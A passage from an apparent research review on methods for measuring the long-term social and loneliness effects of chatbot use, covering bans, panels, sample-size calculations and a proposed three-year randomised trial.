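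Studies of this kind need data from years before ChatGPT's launch. One group of Reddit communities had been shrinking since 2019, three years before the launch, and anyone comparing only the months before and after it might have blamed ChatGPT for the decline. The Reddit study measured posts to strangers, so it cannot show whether people ask family and colleagues for less help.

Bans often affect fewer people than they seem to. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that Italians searched for VPNs, which hide a user's location, and that more of them turned to Tor, a network that can get round blocks. *Beyond Code* (2025) explains that the "banned" group therefore includes people who still use ChatGPT, so studies of the ban underestimate the effect of losing it.

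The school restrictions of September 2026 will last longer, at one year each. New York City banned AI tools for students up to eighth grade, or about age 14 (ABC News, *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students*, 2026). The ban covers nearly 600,000 students (Klein, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, 2026). Los Angeles barred all of its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on the district's devices (Mills Rodrigo, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026).

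Researchers could compare changes in these cities with changes elsewhere, a method called difference in differences. Suppose middle-school students in New York average 40 points on a loneliness scale before the ban and 40.5 a year later, while students in similar cities go from 40 to 41. The estimated effect of the ban is 0.5 − 1.0, or −0.5 points, provided that without the ban, loneliness in New York would have changed as it did in the other cities.

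That condition is hard to check with only two districts, because any other event in Los Angeles that year could look like an effect of the moratorium. New York recommended limits on screen time on the same day it announced its ban. The announcement came a week before classes began, which left almost no time to survey students first, so researchers will depend on surveys schools were already running. Both districts had previously banned ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and were moving towards allowing it again by the following August.

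Studying the restrictions on AI in lessons may show whether students ask teachers and classmates for more help without it. It will show little about confiding in a chatbot at night, because students can still use chatbots on their phones at home. Comparing eighth-graders with ninth-graders would not help with that question either, because New York barred companion chatbots in every grade.

### Long panels, donated chats and simulated users

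A panel study surveys the same people repeatedly without trying to change their habits. It can show how use develops over many years, but it needs at least three surveys that ask the same questions. Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users to pick one main purpose in the first survey and to rate every purpose separately in the second, so they could not compare the answers directly. They also could not tell whether the company had changed its chatbots between surveys.

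Researchers can learn the order of events from day to day by combining donated chats with short daily questionnaires. Someone might report feeling lonely on Monday, chat for two hours on Tuesday and cancel dinner with a friend on Wednesday. A yearly survey would miss this order. Hundreds of days of these records would show whether long chats tend to come before loneliness or after it, though something else, such as an argument with a partner, could still cause both. People who know that researchers will read their chats may also write differently, as Mitchell and colleagues note.

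Companies have far larger records. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI's researchers, used automated programs to classify over 3 million conversations without anyone reading them, and tracked about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature for three months. Logs like these show who uses a chatbot more over time, but not whether those people still see their friends. Outside researchers usually cannot get the logs. One solution would be for users to let a company link their records to surveys run by a university, which would control the analysis.

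Researchers can have a language model play a user, for example someone who is becoming delusional, to see how a chatbot responds without exposing anyone to danger. Simulated users can help researchers check a chatbot before a long trial, but they cannot show how years of chatbot use affect a real person's loneliness. They also become less realistic as conversations get longer, and they may reproduce stereotypes about the people they are supposed to represent.

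| Design | Longest example discussed | What it could show over years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned chatbot or dose | 6 months, with a therapy app | The effect of one version or amount of use compared with another | People drop out or use other chatbots too |
| Repeated breaks | 2 weeks, once | Whether stopping matters more after years of use | Misses changes that take longer to reverse |
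| Encouragement | 4 weeks | The effect on people who use a chatbot because someone asked them to | The difference in use shrinks over time |
| Bans, launches and product changes | About 3 years, for posts on Reddit | Effects on whole communities | Other events happen at the same time |
| Panels | 12 months | How habits and loneliness change in the same people | Cannot fully separate cause from selection |
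| Logs and daily questions | 3 months, for logs alone | The order of events from day to day | Volunteers may be unusual, and companies hold most logs |
| Simulated users | 116 turns of conversation | How a chatbot might behave in long conversations | Says nothing direct about real people |

### How many people a long study needs

The effects in this literature are often around 0.10 standard deviations, and it takes a lot of people to detect a difference that small. For a trial with two equal groups, the usual formula is:

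people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²

Here d is the effect size and r is the correlation between people's scores at the start and at the end. The 1.96 comes from the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. If d is 0.10 and the researchers have no starting scores, r is set to 0 and they need about 1,570 people in each group.

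Adjusting for starting scores reduces the number of people a study needs, because those scores account for much of the difference between people. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.7, the study needs 51% as many people (1 − r²), or about 800 per group. That correlation will probably fall over several years, and at 0.5 the study would need about 1,180 per group. If only 37% of participants stay, as in the year-long study of Character.AI users, researchers have to recruit about 2,160 per group to finish with 800.

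Averaging several follow-up surveys also reduces the number of people a study needs, as the economist David McKenzie showed in 2012. If the correlation between any two surveys is 0.7, a study that would need 800 people per group with one follow-up needs about 450 with four. But averaging hides any change between the first follow-up and the last, so a study of whether an effect grows needs enough people to measure it at each survey.

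Recruiting more people makes up for the precision lost to dropout, but not for the bias. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 86% of one group and 74% of the other finished, so the people who remained may no longer have been comparable. Researchers can work out how large the bias could be with a method that the economist David Lee published in 2009. They remove the surplus people from the group with less dropout, once by taking out the highest scorers and once by taking out the lowest, and report both results. By a rough calculation, the range for these dropout rates would extend about 0.25 standard deviations either side of the estimate, more than twice the effect that Zhao and colleagues found. The true bias is probably much smaller, but only better retention can narrow that range.

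Angelucci and colleagues kept 82% of their participants for six months and paid them only $15 each. Before random assignment, they asked the women to sign a pledge to take part. They promised the control group the app afterwards and asked participants about their mood each week in a WhatsApp message they could answer with one emoji. Most of the participants lost from the Character.AI study had left the recruitment website, so a long study should also collect participants' own contact details.

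### Comparison groups that use AI anyway

A control group today is full of people who use AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the standard approach, called intention to treat, in which researchers compare everyone as originally assigned, whether or not they followed instructions. This keeps the groups comparable but dilutes the effect:

measured difference = effect of use × (share who use it in the encouraged group − share who use it in the control group)

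Suppose that confiding in a chatbot every day raises loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations. If 80% of the encouraged group do this, and 30% of the control group do it anyway, the measured difference between the groups is 0.10 × 0.5, or 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people, so the study needs about 3,200 per group instead of 800. If only 37% stay in the study, the researchers have to recruit about 8,650 per group, or 17,300 in total.

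Researchers can estimate the effect of using an app by dividing the difference in outcomes between people who were and weren't offered it by the difference in their rates of use. About 87% of the women offered Mindsurf downloaded it, so an average benefit of 0.29 standard deviations among those offered the app implies about 0.33 among those who downloaded it. This estimate is reliable only when the difference in use is large. If the difference is five percentage points, the division also multiplies any chance error by twenty.

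People who have never used a chatbot would make a cleaner control group, but they are increasingly rare in rich countries, and those who avoid AI in 2026 probably differ from others in age, work or attitudes. Search engines also show AI summaries to people who never asked for them. Researchers can still compare more use with less, or personal conversations with purely practical ones, but they can hardly use an ordinary trial to find out what people's lives would be like if chatbots did not exist.

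### Effects on friends and classmates

A trial would underestimate the harm if a student's chatbot use also made a friend in the control group lonelier. Researchers can address this by randomising whole schools or groups of friends, so that most people who affect each other get the same treatment.

Assigning whole schools to groups takes more people than assigning students individually, because students at the same school resemble one another. Researchers multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of students surveyed per school and ICC is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. With 100 students per school and an ICC of 0.02, the multiplier is 2.98. A study that would need 800 people per group with individual assignment would then need about 2,400, or 24 schools per group.

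To measure the spillover, researchers could encourage a quarter of the students in some schools and three-quarters in others to use chatbots. Any difference between unencouraged students in the two groups of schools would then come from their classmates' use. *Peer Encouragement Designs in Causal Inference with Partial Interference* (2016) develops a related method. The approach works only if encouraging one student does not directly persuade others, so the invitations should be private.

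### Models and expectations

Companies replace their models within months, so a three-year trial of a particular chatbot would be testing an obsolete one by the end. Kirk and colleagues avoided changes by running an open model themselves, but it was much smaller than the leading systems and will seem dated in a few years. A long trial could instead assign each group a type of chatbot behavior. One group might always get the company's current model as released, while another gets the same model with less flattery, and both would switch to new models on the same day.

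Researchers could also enrol people in waves. In any given month, people who joined a year ago and people who joined six months ago would be talking to the same model, so differences between them would come from length of use or from differences between the waves.

Participants' expectations can also affect their answers. Angelucci and colleagues tested for this by telling a random subset of participants what the study was trying to show. The app's measured benefit was no larger among these women, or among the participants most inclined to give answers that make them look good. Researchers can run the same checks in a trial of breaks from chatbots. If they compare two versions of a chatbot, they may not need to tell participants which one they have, though participants can easily notice a very plain or very affectionate manner.

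### Measuring what people do

Questionnaires can track loneliness well, but self-reports of habits are less reliable, and some outcomes need a different test. Kirk and colleagues counted how many people chose to say goodbye to the AI, but researchers couldn't repeat this test every year because the goodbye is final. Fréget and colleagues asked people how much money they would want to give up generative AI for a week. Researchers could make the offer real, paying some participants the amount they named, and repeat it each year. If the price rises while people say they enjoy chatting less, they have come to want AI more while liking it less.

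Trust games with real money can show whether people become less willing to rely on others. To test how people treat others in conversation, researchers could pay participants to talk to a stranger for ten minutes, then ask the stranger how attentive and patient the participant was, without revealing which group the participant was in. People who have come to find others tiring might still rate themselves as friendly, but the stranger would notice if they were unfriendly.

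A yearly test could show whether people get worse at telling humans from machines. Each year, researchers would need new conversations written by people and by current models, and a score that separates the ability to tell them apart from a general tendency to suspect a machine. Everyone's scores may fall as models improve, so researchers would need to compare groups tested in the same year.

Mitchell and colleagues propose estimating people's psychological state from what they write to a chatbot, which would reduce the number of questionnaires participants fill in. But a model trained to guess loneliness from text may instead detect signs of age or education, and it may miss lonely people who never mention being lonely. Researchers would have to check the estimates against questionnaires repeatedly, especially outside the Western countries where psychologists developed most of the scales.

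### A three-year trial

The following trial could separate the four views of what chatbots do. It would enrol adults who already use a chatbot at least weekly for personal conversations, and recruit extra people with few friends. Researchers would randomly assign them to one of three groups for three years:

- The ordinary group gets a free subscription to a leading assistant and uses it as they like.
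- The plain group gets the same assistant, adjusted so that it flatters less and never claims feelings.
- The reduced group keeps AI for practical tasks and gets a small weekly payment for taking personal matters elsewhere.

Comparing the ordinary group with the reduced group would show the effect of confiding in a chatbot, and comparing the ordinary group with the plain group would show the effect of the chatbot's manner.

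| Comparison | Replacement | Support | Selection and small effects | Changed standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time with people, reduced group against ordinary | More | No more, and perhaps less | Same | About the same |
| Loneliness among people with few friends, reduced against ordinary | Lower | Higher | Same | Little different |
| Satisfaction with friends, plain group against ordinary | Same, if both chat for equally long | Same or lower | Same | Higher |

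If people in the plain group chat much less, the last comparison would mix the effects of the chatbot's manner with those of time spent using it, so the researchers would need usage records from all three groups.

The trial would need about 2,730 people per group, or 8,200 in all, to detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations on people who follow their assignment. This assumes that starting scores correlate at 0.6 with scores three years later, that each assigned pattern of chatbot use is 70 percentage points more common in the group assigned to it than in the comparison group, and that 75% of people stay in the trial. If it enrolled equal numbers of isolated and well-connected people, it could also detect a difference of about 0.20 standard deviations between the effects on the two. It might miss a smaller difference, which is a weakness because supporters of chatbots expect the benefits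 to go mainly to isolated people. Paying the group asked to reduce its chatbot use $10 a week per person for three years would cost about $4.3 million.

| When | What researchers do |
|---|---|
| Four months before assignment | Survey everyone three times, to learn their usual level of loneliness, and ask each person to invite a friend or relative |
| Start | Assign people to groups, in three waves six months apart |
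| Every 3 months | Ask about loneliness, satisfaction with friends and trust in other people |
| Every 6 months | Send short questions for a week about who people are with, and survey the friends |
| Every 12 months | Run the trust game, the conversation with a stranger and the test of telling humans from machines |
| After 3 years | End the assignments and payments |
| 1, 6 and 12 months later | Repeat the main surveys |

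Surveys taken after the chatbot use ends would show which effects persist. Friends could report whether the participant had become harder to reach or quicker to take offence, and whether they themselves felt lonelier. Their reports would capture some of the effects that spread to other people, although a city-wide change in manners would still affect all three groups.

The trial should not give anyone a chatbot that is friendlier or more flattering than those already on sale, so it could not measure the harm that a worse product might do. It should exclude children, and people who rely on a chatbot to get through suicidal crises, because taking away a source of comfort could be dangerous. The results would not apply to some of the people doctors and parents worry about most. An independent committee should review the data every few months and stop an arm of the trial if the participants in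 it are clearly doing worse.

Over three years, people may also come to regret what they agreed to share. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, in which researchers ask for consent repeatedly and participants can change their answer. Software on the participant's phone could classify the chats and send researchers only totals, such as minutes spent on personal topics. Because researchers would not see the chats, they would need to say in advance whether the software will alert anyone if a participant writes about suicide. The chats can also contain the secrets of relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part, which is another reason to keep the text on the phone.
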